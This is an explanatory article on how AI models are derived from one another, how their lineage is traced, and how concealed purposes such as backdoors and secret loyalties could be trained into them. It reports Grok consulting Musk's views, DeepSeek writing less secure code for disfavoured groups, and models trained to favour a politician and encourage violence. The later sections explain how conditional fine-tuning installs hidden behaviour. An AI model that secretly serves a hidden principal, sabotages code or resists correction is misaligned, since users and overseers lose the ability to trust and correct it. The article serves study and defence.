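# Hidden purposes in AI models derived from other models, and how a model's lineage is traced

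## How one model is made from another and what counts as descent

Most AI models in use today began as another model. Training a large language model (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word) from scratch takes enormous amounts of computing power and text, whereas altering a finished one may take only an afternoon on a single machine. A derived model is one made by altering another model, which is called its parent. A model's lineage is all its ancestors and the links between them.

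People ask about a model's lineage because a licence on the parent may bind whoever distributes the child, and because a security flaw in the parent may turn up in the child. A less familiar worry is that whoever alters a model can train in behaviour that users never hear about, such as a preference for one supplier's products or a weakness in the code it writes for particular customers. How far someone could hide such a purpose, and how well anyone else could find it, depends partly on what passes from parent to child and on whether an outsider can identify the parent.

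Families of models can be large. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing them. One of their examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen were direct children, and only two of those had children of their own.

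### Weights, pretraining and checkpoints

A language model's architecture specifies how many layers of computation it has, how wide they are and in what order they run. Its weights are the numbers used in those computations, often billions of them, arranged in large tables called matrices. Architectures are mostly public and similar to one another. Cisco, the American networking and security company, points out that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks. So most differences in behavior between models of the same design come from their weights. A model also has a tokenizer, which splits text into the units (tokens) that the model processes, and developers often reuse one another's tokenizers.

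Pretraining produces the first useful set of weights. The developer fills the matrices with random numbers and runs huge quantities of text through the model. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The developer periodically saves all the weights to a file, called a checkpoint. A released model is a checkpoint that the developer published or put into service.

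During pretraining, only the developer's staff can change the weights directly, though anyone who gets text into the training data has some influence. If the developer then publishes the checkpoint, anyone who downloads it can alter their copy. If the developer keeps the file and sells access through an API (an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers), outsiders cannot change the weights directly, although some developers will run extra training on data that a customer supplies.

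### Ways of making a new model from an old one

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more selective set of data, such as questions paired with good answers. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) represents it as θ′ = FT(θ, D, c), where θ is the existing weights, D is the new data and c is the training configuration. Training adjusts θ to minimise the sum of −log p(y | x) over the pairs in D, where x is a prompt and y is the answer the trainer wants. A smaller sum means that the wanted answers have become more probable. θ′ is a child of θ because training starts from the parent's weights rather than from random numbers.

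Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can fine-tune them, including a contractor. Ogawa and colleagues describe a case in which a company hires a vendor to fine-tune a model and can then use the result only through an API. The vendor has had full control of the weights, which the company has never seen.

Continued pretraining is the same operation as fine-tuning, on a larger scale. The maker resumes next-token training on a large body of text, perhaps in a new language or from a specialist field, and sometimes also replaces part of the tokenizer's vocabulary. This costs more than ordinary fine-tuning and can move the weights further from their starting values. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two measures that compare weights directly gave clearly lower similarity between parent and child for some fine-tuned models, and attributes the drop to extensive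 training.

Adapters leave the parent's weights unchanged. The usual kind, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), trains a pair of thin matrices to go alongside each large one. The product of the pair has the same shape as the large matrix, and the model computes with the sum of the two. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of weights in an adapter as its rank times the number of inputs plus outputs. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many. For a square matrix of width n and an adapter of rank r, the share is 2r/n, so for a given rank it shrinks as models get wider. *LoRA* reports reducing the number of weights to train by a factor of 10,000 on GPT-3, a model with 175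 billion weights.

The small percentage of numbers stored is a poor measure of an adapter's influence. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning in quality on the four models its inventors tried. An adapter's maker can distribute it as a small separate file, and a user who loads a stranger's adapter lets that stranger change every matrix it attaches to. The maker can instead permanently add the product of the adapter's two matrices to the parent's matrices. The resulting file is the same size as the parent's, and all 16.8 million entries may differ, although 131,072 numbers determined the differences.

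In distillation, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. A trainer who can see the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token can teach the student to match them. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Google reported training two smaller versions of its Gemma 2 model on a larger teacher's predictions. A trainer with less access can collect the teacher's written answers and fine-tune the student on those. The student's trainer never needs to hold the teacher's weights, and the teacher's owner has some influence over the student without being able to change it directly.

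Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic. In the simplest merge, each new weight equals α times the corresponding weight in model A plus (1 − α) times the corresponding weight in model B. Merging requires no training data or training run, only checkpoints whose matrices have the same shapes. People therefore do it at home, and they can do it without knowing what the makers of the parent models put into them.

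Two further techniques make models smaller. In pruning, the maker sets individual weights to zero or removes whole rows or layers, then usually trains what remains to recover lost performance. Meta reported making the two smallest text models in its Llama 3.2 series by pruning Llama 3.1 and then distilling. Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each with less precision. A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model needs about a quarter of the memory, but nearly every weight differs slightly from the original because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number.

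People other than the original developers often do this compressing. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, traced 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Among the most popular models, quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads in the latest year. A user who downloads a compressed copy from one of them trusts the repackager as well as the developer.

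Finally, direct editing changes a model without training it on a body of examples. The editor works out which matrices carry a particular association, such as the one between a country and its capital, and calculates a change that replaces it. One well-known kind of edit adds to a matrix the product of a single column and a single row, which is the same form of change that a rank-1 adapter makes. For the matrix above, the column and row together contain 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% of the number in the full matrix. The editor needs the weights and some skill, but very little computing power.

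### What an outsider can see, and what a test result means

Someone checking a model's origin may have much less information than the person who altered it. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read answers. With white-box access, they have the weights, so they can compare them directly with another model's and observe the model's internal activity as it processes text. Ogawa and colleagues use an intermediate level they call grey-box access, in which the tester supplies a text and sees the probability the model assigns to each token.

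A descent test usually returns a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a match. The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that the test labels as related. Testers can estimate it only on pairs whose history they know. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a free program that compares two models' weights and settings, was tested on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. It got four wrong, and Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes all four as cases of extreme transformation, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer model half as wide. All four were related pairs that the kit missed, so it produced no false positives on the 56 unrelated pairs.

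That is a good result on a small sample. A test with a true false-positive rate of 5% would make no errors on 56 unrelated pairs about one time in eighteen. At that rate, a user who scanned a model against the roughly 150 base models in the kit's database should expect seven or eight false matches, even if the model descended from none of them.

The p-value of a result is the probability that a pair of unrelated models would score at least as high as the pair being tested. To estimate it, a tester needs control models that are known to be unrelated to the suspect. If the tested pair outscores all of 99 control pairs, the p-value is about 0.01. The probability of descent also depends on how plausible descent was before the test, so this p-value does not mean that descent is 99% likely. The p-value also means little unless the controls resemble the suspect in everything but parentage.

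### Cisco's definition of descent

None of these techniques comes with an agreed rule for when the result counts as a descendant. The most explicit attempt at one is the Model Provenance Constitution, which Cisco published in April 2026 alongside its kit. It defines provenance as the "verifiable derivation history of a model's trained weights". Two models have a provenance link if at least one of five conditions holds:

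- Direct descent: the maker started training from the other model's trained checkpoint.
- Indirect descent: the maker distilled the model from the other as teacher.
- Mechanical transformation: the maker quantised, pruned, merged or converted the other model.
- Identity: one file is an exact copy of the other.
- Transitivity: any sequence of these steps connects the two.

Most of the techniques above fit these conditions easily. Direct editing is not named in the conditions or in the longer accompanying list of nine mechanisms, but it fits most naturally under mechanical transformation because it changes a trained checkpoint without training it.

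Cisco also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not create a link on their own, including a shared architecture, vocabulary, training objective or random seed. Independent reproductions count as unrelated to the models they imitate. So do models of different sizes from the same family. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Llama 2 with 13 billion are independent under this rule because Meta trained each from scratch. Cisco's reason is that a looser rule would extend a licence to every model of the same design and give auditors too many false alarms.

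Cisco accepts any of three kinds of evidence for a link between two models: official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints (by matching file hashes, comparing layers or rerunning the derivation), or third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Similar names and architectures are never enough. If the evidence remains unclear, Cisco labels the pair "independent".

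This is a proposal from Cisco, which sells security products for AI. It has no legal force, and Cisco says it will revise the text as techniques change. Others define descent differently. Ogawa and colleagues, for instance, treat fine-tuning as the only parent-child relation, which excludes merged models and models trained by distillation.

Defaulting to "independent" builds in a judgement about which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability that two models are related, F the harm of wrongly declaring a link and M the harm of missing a real one. Declaring a link has the lower expected harm when p is greater than F/(F + M). This threshold is 90% if a false link does nine times the harm of a missed one, and 10% if the reverse is true.

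Licence disputes look like the first situation. In a South Korean example from January 2026, the head of the start-up Sionic AI publicly alleged that Upstage's model Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Upstage was then competing in a government programme that did not accept derivatives of foreign models. The allegation rested on a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' layer-normalisation weights, a small set of scaling factors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 1 is a perfect match. The next day, Upstage's chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 industry and government officials at a briefing, Digital Today reported. The same outlet later reported that the accuser had apologised.

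Sionic AI then redid its comparison with proper controls in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, also scored 0.99 against both Solar and GLM, because these scaling factors are nearly all positive in any model. Once the analysts subtracted each list's average, the correlation between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01, while INTELLECT-3, which is a fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, stayed at about 1.0. *AttnDiff* (2026), which presents another descent test, warns that a wrong attribution can lead to legal accusations against legitimate open-source developers.

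Security work is closer to the second situation. A false alarm there mostly means spending time on more checks, whereas a missed link may leave a compromised model in service. Cisco says other safeguards, such as manual review and forensic analysis, will catch what the label misses. Some readers may be reluctant to rely heavily on those safeguards, and there are two reasons to agree with them.

Some of those safeguards depend on knowing the lineage first. Ogawa and colleagues, for example, cite a method for detecting backdoors (fixed responses that a fixed signal sets off) that relies on the parent's weights and works less well without them. The default also helps makers who hide a model's origins, because stripping out the records creates the uncertainty that leads to the label "independent". A security team would do better to record such a pair as unresolved and treat the models as related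 until someone shows that they aren't.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a laboratory starts from random weights and trains a student only on a rival model's published answers. Under Cisco's second condition, the student descends from the rival. But shared training data does not count as a link, and published answers become training data once someone puts them in a file. The Constitution sets no threshold between a student trained only on another model's answers, which is clearly distillation, and a model whose web data happened to include some chatbot text, which hardly is. Cisco lists synthetic data among the questions it leaves open.

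Descent is even harder to prove for a distilled model, because the student never contained any of the teacher's weights. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* predicted that shared lineage explained an internal arrangement common to many small models, but found that TinyLlama, trained from scratch without a teacher, showed it more strongly than the two distilled Llama 3.2 models. One property cannot settle the matter, but a distilled student will often meet the definition of a descendant and still be classed as independent because there is too little evidence of its descent, even though a teacher's traits can sometimes pass to it through the teacher's data.

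Cisco's list includes merging and sets no minimum share, so a model that takes 95% of each weight from A and 5% from B is a child of both. If A and B are both fine-tunes of a common parent P, their weights can be written as P + a and P + b, where a and b are the changes made by fine-tuning. The merge is then P + 0.95a + 0.05b. It contains B's changes at a twentieth of their original size, and only a test can show whether the behaviour they produced survives. European Union guidance, by contrast, sets a threshold, measured in training compute, for when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties.

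The South Korean programme had to rule on a Naver Cloud model that took a small part, the encoder that turns images into numbers, from Alibaba's Qwen. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that the company called the use minimal and said it had an encoder of its own. The government still eliminated the company for using the Qwen encoder's weights without modification. In The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the vice science minister says a team that used an open model should have shown efforts to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with its own data. In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argues instead that what matters is the rights a team holds and its power to modify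 and run the model independently.

Two models can share an architecture and tokenizer without being related. According to Cisco, OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 share both, but their makers trained each from scratch. StableLM and Pythia share a tokenizer but no weights. Cisco's kit does not quite follow Cisco's definition, because its first stage compares configuration files and returns "Confirmed Match" if the architectures match closely enough, without checking the weights. The kit did classify OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 correctly, but under the published scoring rules it would classify an independent reproduction with an identical configuration file as a relative.

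The Constitution also leaves a security gap. Someone who planted material in a developer's training data could affect every model the developer trained on it, whatever its size. The Constitution treats those models as independent of one another, so an investigator who found one affected model and followed only provenance links would not think to check the others.

The last case is a version of the ship of Theseus. A maker retrains the first layer of a parent model until none of its original weights remain, then does the same to each later layer in turn. The final model may share no weight with the parent. Under the Constitution it is still a descendant, because each round began from a trained checkpoint and descent is transitive. Descent therefore depends on a model's history, not on its resemblance to the parent. The answer is less certain under the Korean rule, since the maker has replaced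 every weight but never reset them all at once. In practice, the answer would depend on whether anyone kept the intermediate checkpoints.

### Why lineage is a graph

Fine-tuning gives each new model one parent, so a family made only by fine-tuning forms a tree. Merging gives a model several parents. Laufer and colleagues draw merges this way, and in *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), a study of image models, each of five merges descends from both of its sources. Distillation adds another kind of link, in which a model learns from another model's answers. *Stemma* (2026) lists a public model named "mistral7b-distilled-from-deepseek-r1-qwen32b". Going by the name, its weights come from Mistral 7B and its training answers from a Qwen model that had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1, so it would have ancestors from three companies. Which model counts as its parent depends on whether "parent"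 means the source of its weights or of its training answers.

The links between models run from parent to child. A child can inherit a flaw from its parent, but a flaw added by the child's maker does not affect the parent. Similarity between two models does not show which came from the other, and it can also be a poor guide to how closely they are related. Laufer and colleagues found that two children of one parent resemble each other more, in their published descriptions, than either resembles the parent. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* gives a documented tree in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are both children of 1.2, although the version numbers suggest that 1.5 came from 1.4.

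The graphs also contain no loops, because nobody can train a checkpoint from one that does not exist yet. Companies, however, can build on each other's models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes American firms that accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models by distillation, while other American developers build products on Chinese open models. A lineage record therefore has to name particular checkpoints, since a description like "based on Qwen" is too vague to trace.

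Records of a model's descent are often poor. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) gathered 455 models from Hugging Face whose descriptions named a base model, and found 383 chains of one step, 118 of two and 13 of three. Developers name the base model voluntarily, and nobody verifies what they write. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of all models had no descriptive page, and that a child's page was on average half as long as its parent's. The licence also changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, usually to a more permissive one and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms.

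## What it means for a model to serve a concealed purpose

An investigator who has traced a model to its parent still has to decide what would count as a concealed purpose. Every model does things its users never hear about. Most are errors or side effects of training, and some are commercial choices the seller didn't think worth mentioning.

### Four elements

A concealed purpose has four elements:

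- A principal: the party whose interests the behaviour serves, and for whose benefit someone installed it.
- A condition: the circumstances in which the behaviour appears, such as a phrase, a topic or a type of customer.
- The behaviour itself, which may be one fixed response or a wide range of actions.
- Concealment: someone knows about the behaviour and keeps it from the people who use or check the model.

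Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a purchasing assistant for a hospital and secretly trains it to rank one supplier higher on large orders. The supplier is the principal, a large order is the condition, the higher ranking is the behaviour, and the contractor's silence is the concealment. If the contractor had disclosed the preference, the hospital could have asked for a different assistant. *AI loyalty* (2020) describes many AI systems as having built-in conflicts of interest that subtly benefit their creators or funders, and recommends that designers reduce these conflicts and make them transparent.

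Several other things look like a concealed purpose from outside:

| | Principal | Condition | Behaviour | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Whoever planted it, or their client | A fixed signal | A fixed response | Yes |
| Narrow secret loyalty | A particular party | One topic or type of situation | A limited set of favours | Yes |
| Broad secret loyalty | A particular party | Any good opportunity | Whatever the model computes would help | Yes |
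| Disclosed customisation | The developer or a customer | Any | Any | No |
| Accidental bias | None, though someone may benefit | Often a topic | A consistent slant | Not unless someone finds it and keeps quiet |
| Unknown flaw | None | Unknown | An error | No, since nobody knows |

The distinction between accidental bias and a concealed purpose is the least stable, because the first can become the second. A developer might discover after release that its model favours the developer's own products, and say nothing because sales are up. That bias was unintended, but if the developer deliberately carries it over into the next version, that version has a concealed purpose, even though it behaves the same way.

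### From a fixed response to a broad loyalty

The phrase "secret loyalty" comes from a small, recent literature. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* applies it to a model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. A summary of the accompanying research agenda, published by Joe Kwon and nine co-authors in May 2026, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. This requirement makes a large difference to the real cases below.

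Dave Banerjee explains in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) that secret loyalties vary in two ways. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty shows. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions rather than producing one the attacker specified in advance. A backdoor is low on both. The Qwen models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which researchers trained to favour one politician, are slightly higher, and a model that served its principal at every opportunity would be highest.

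Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also place systematic ideological bias on the scale. They worry about it least, because evaluators can detect a consistent slant by asking enough political questions. They point out that the same method of attack, such as planting training data, might produce a backdoor or a broad loyalty, depending on how capable the model is.

### The case for worrying, and the objections

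The position paper's argument starts with motive, and its possible principals include hostile states and AI company executives. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers, and company insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely. They single out executives because senior staff can often override security controls. They largely dismiss criminals who want money, since ransomware pays better and takes less skill.

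All of these actors also have something to lose. States risk retaliation, for example, and employees risk prosecution. Powerful actors can often get what they want openly, since a government can pass a law and an owner can publish instructions for the model. The position paper's reply is that open loyalties attract market pressure and public scrutiny, which secret ones are designed to evade. This is convincing for sabotaged code, which no customer would accept, but less convincing for a political slant that a government already requires by law.

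Banerjee and Aarne's dismissal of criminals applies to the most advanced models, which are hard to tamper with, but it applies poorly to derived models. Someone who distributes a popular compressed copy can alter it without breaking into anything, and fine-tuning a small model is cheap. The further a model is from its original developer, the more people might have had both a reason and a chance to alter it.

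The second premise is that the potential harm is growing. A chatbot with a secret loyalty can slant its answers, but an agent (a model that takes actions, such as editing and running code) can do damage directly. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that introduces exploitable bugs only into American software. Forethought, a research organisation, developed a larger worry in its 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*. Its later *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that such attacks could be catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty.

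That scenario needs a lot to go right for the attacker. Banerjee gives the example of an attacker who inserts a loyalty in month nine of a year-long training run. The remaining three months of ordinary training might erase it, so the attacker must also train the model to resist correction. Models from rival companies could also check the compromised model's work, because one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. Banerjee thinks this safeguard may not last, since he expects one company to pull well ahead of the others. These objections apply only to the catastrophic version, because a coding assistant that weakens one customer's software does harm even if it has no successors.

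The third premise is that defences against backdoors may not work on loyalties. Some detection tools search for a small change to the input that reliably produces a large change in the output. A broad loyalty has no fixed trigger or response for these tools to find. But it does have a principal, so an auditor can test for favouritism towards named candidates. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals for the leading companies' models, or 500 to 2,000 if one includes every insider with access to training. Each test takes a lot of work, because the auditor has to build many realistic situations in which that party's interests are at stake. For a derived model the list would be long, because it would also have to cover contractors, suppliers and repackagers.

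It is also unclear whether anyone can train a broad loyalty. A backdoor only requires the model to learn one link between a signal and a response, while a broad loyalty requires it to learn a goal that carries over to situations the training never covered. Banerjee considers an attacker who wants a model to favour Kim Jong Un's positions in conversations about Korea. The training might instead produce a model that supports authoritarian governments in general, which would expose the attack. Researchers have seen this kind of spillover, called emergent misalignment, in models fine-tuned only on insecure code, which went on to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans in unrelated conversations.

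One reply is that a large model's weights already encode who the well-known principals are, what they want and how covert partisans behave, so training only has to connect these. Banerjee adds that two experiments with trained-in loyalties found no spillover. But those loyalties were narrow, so the results are weak evidence about a general goal. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes a research stream led by two people who co-wrote the agenda, still says catastrophic loyalties may become possible in the future. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, though they expected this to change soon.

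There is good reason to check models for narrow loyalties now, since people have built models with them, but the case for preparing against broad loyalties rests on a forecast.

### Grok and its owner's opinions

The position paper cites Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a warning. In July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. In *Grok* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. It searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that in another user's test, 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk's views. According to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*,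 journalists at TechCrunch got similar results on immigration and abortion.

Three of the four elements seem to be present: a possible principal, a condition (a contested question) and a behaviour. The fourth, concealment, is doubtful because anyone who opened Grok's displayed reasoning could see the searches.

The behaviour was also less consistent than the position paper's word "systematically" suggests. Willison mentions another user who asked the same question and got the answer "Palestine" after Grok searched for its own earlier statements. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", he got a long comparison of both sides. He also read Grok's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation. It included an instruction to find sources representing all sides and didn't mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok had information that xAI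 built it and that Musk owned xAI, and that a request for its own opinion therefore led it to Musk's.

xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It then added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI had an obvious interest in calling the behaviour unintended, but the explanation does fit the effect of the word "you".

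Someone who controls the prompt could test this further by telling Grok that a different company built it and seeing whose opinions it looks up. If it searched for the opinions of that company's owner, the cause would be a general tendency to defer to its maker. If it still searched for Musk's, training had probably singled him out. Even that result wouldn't show whether anyone at xAI intended this. Finding out would require examining the training examples and the instructions given to the people who rated Grok's answers.

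### DeepSeek and insecure code

The evidence about DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is more extensive and harder to interpret. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied the description of the client (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). It tried 121 wordings and sent each prompt five times. Another language model scored the code for security and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

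With no added description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. That is an increase of 43%, or about eight percentage points, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%.

Each wording produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 independent answers, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons, we would expect three or four such gaps even if the words made no difference. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code, and similar results across several sensitive terms would be harder to attribute to chance. But CrowdStrike gives the rate for only one wording, and Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the company picked an especially bad one.

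*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz, tried to repeat the result. It tested two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result, because with 100 answers per wording, a real rise from 19% to 27% would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. The judge also rated about 85% of the code vulnerable without any triggers, which left little room for that rate to rise. A larger test, on 282 samples graded by an automatic code checker, found no noticeable difference either.

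The evidence on refusals is stronger. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. It often produced a detailed plan for the task before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without DeepSeek's app, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals.

Other tests of DeepSeek's political behaviour don't always separate the effects of the weights from those of the service around them. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured how far a model's answers differ from those of other companies' models. On China-related questions, R1 stood out on DeepSeek's own website, but not when Amazon hosted it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that a later model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving factually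 grounded criticism of China.

Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", which could explain the refusals without any concealed purpose. The rules don't call for insecure code, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write it. CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which political training may have given the model negative associations with certain names, which then affected its code.

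Some details favour that explanation. According to the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), the model also wrote worse code for the Islamic State, which is opposed almost everywhere. The faults were also crude. One program for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't valid code, and a website for Uyghurs left its administration page open to everyone. A saboteur would more likely want a working program with a security hole that only they could use. Darin LaHood, an American congressman quoted by Uren, nevertheless took the findings as proof that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal".

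Training examples that paired these groups with flawed code would be evidence of design, as would one recurring flaw that a particular party could exploit. Altered versions of R1 might provide evidence of accident. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes independent teams that fine-tuned the model on uncensored answers, which is itself a disclosed customisation. If the code gap exists and disappears in those versions, it becomes more plausible that the gap is a side effect of political training.

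CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often in a more extreme form, in a smaller Llama model trained on R1's answers. Whatever caused the pattern in R1, someone who trains their own model on R1's answers could reproduce it without knowing it exists.

### Secret responses planted by owners

Some developers install hidden behaviour to protect their models. The owner trains the model to give a specific answer, different from its normal one, when a secret phrase comes before a particular query. If the owner later suspects that another model is a copy, they can enter the phrase and the query and check for that answer. Researchers have called such mechanisms "positive backdoors".

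Li and Kim (2026), in *Retire the “Positive Backdoor” Label*, object to the term "positive backdoor" because it suggests that good intentions make the mechanism safe. They prefer "secret alignment" and argue that everyone should presume these protections insecure until rigorous tests show otherwise. They tested three such protections on 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. The first, an ownership mark, responded to its trigger essentially every time. The second, which unlocks restricted knowledge for holders of a secret key, did clearly worse than its inventors reported and often blocked legitimate requests. The third uses a hidden phrase to keep a model safe after customers fine-tune it.

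Some critics consider every backdoor malicious. Li and Kim reply that the mechanism is neutral and that a neutral name makes it easier to set standards. Other critics would rather use cryptography and access controls. Li and Kim reply that owners will adopt triggers anyway because they are cheap, so somebody should test them. That is a fair argument for testing, but it doesn't show that a trigger should ever be the main protection for sensitive information.

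An ownership mark can have all four elements of a concealed purpose: it serves the owner, it depends on a secret condition, it produces a set response, and users don't know about that response. An owner can remove most of the concealment by announcing that the mark exists and what it does, while keeping the trigger phrase private. An auditor who finds an unexplained trigger can then compare it with the announcement. Without an announcement, the auditor can't easily tell the owner's mark from an intruder's backdoor.

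### Disposition and intention

With access to the weights, researchers can show that a model has a disposition and sometimes locate part of its cause. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature related to alignment with Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and describes a test of how the feature affects answers to 30 politically sensitive questions. Arbabi and Kerschbaum state that their method measures how far a model deviates from other models and does not determine whether anyone intended the deviation.

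Even in principle, inspecting a model's files can't always show whether its developer slanted the training data on purpose. Suppose two developers train from the same starting point on the same data, in the same order, but one included slanted documents deliberately and the other collected them without noticing. With identical software and hardware settings, they could end up with exactly the same weights.

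Some behaviours encoded in a model's weights are still unlikely to be accidental. Ordinary training, for example, is very unlikely to produce a model that inserts a particular security hole only after a long random string. But training data can produce a slant towards a famous owner or against an unpopular group in many ways without anyone intending it.

If the hospital finds that its purchasing assistant favours one supplier, it can stop using the assistant without knowing why. Accusing the contractor requires the training data, a record of who chose that data, and preferably the messages in which those people discussed the supplier.

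## Training a hidden loyalty into a derived model

To make the purchasing assistant secretly favour a supplier, the hospital's contractor would need access to its weights or training data, and the training would have to produce the preference. The assistant would have to behave normally the rest of the time, or the hospital would reject it. The extra sales would also have to justify the risk of getting caught. Experiments show that people can train narrow hidden preferences into small models without obvious side effects. There is much less evidence about who would do this outside a laboratory.

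### Why training can make behaviour conditional

The sum that fine-tuning minimises has a separate term, −log p(y | x), for each prompt x and answer y, so a trainer can ask for one kind of answer after some prompts and another kind after the rest. Suppose that a special condition holds in one set of examples, S, and not in the remaining set, N. The trainer then minimises

L(θ) = −Σ_S log p(y | x) − Σ_N log p(y | x)

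where the examples in S contain the special answer and those in N the ordinary one. If the model can tell the two sorts of prompt apart, a single set of weights θ can make both sums small.

Developers routinely use this to teach a model to answer French questions in French, or to refuse a request for a poison while still giving advice on getting rid of rats.

The ordinary examples determine how narrow the behaviour is. If the contractor trains the assistant only on large orders that one supplier wins, the rule "always choose this supplier" fits the data as well as "choose this supplier on large orders". Adding small orders where the assistant chooses a supplier on merit rules out "always choose this supplier". But the model might still respond to the price, the number of items or the department that usually places big orders, and the contractor may not know exactly which condition it has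 learned.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned "conditional instruction". Unlike a malicious function hidden in ordinary software, this instruction has no lines of code that a reviewer could read. It exists only in the combined effect of many of the fine-tuned model's weights, most of which also help produce its ordinary answers.

### A loyalty to one politician

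The most direct evidence comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, published in May 2026. Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger built model organisms, models with a deliberate, known flaw that others can use to test detection methods. They fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to favour one politician, whom they do not name. They trained the models to encourage users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, even towards violence or sabotage. In other conversations, they trained the models to act as normal assistants and refuse such requests.

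The researchers then tested the models on new conversations written by a different AI model. Some matched the condition, and others were near misses, in which the user either had no extreme intentions or had them but supported a different politician. The table gives the share of conversations in which the loyalty appeared.

| Model | Matching conversations | No extreme intentions | Different politician |
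|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, trained without near misses | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |
| 7 billion, loyalty examples 12.5% of data | 61.5% | 0% | 0% |
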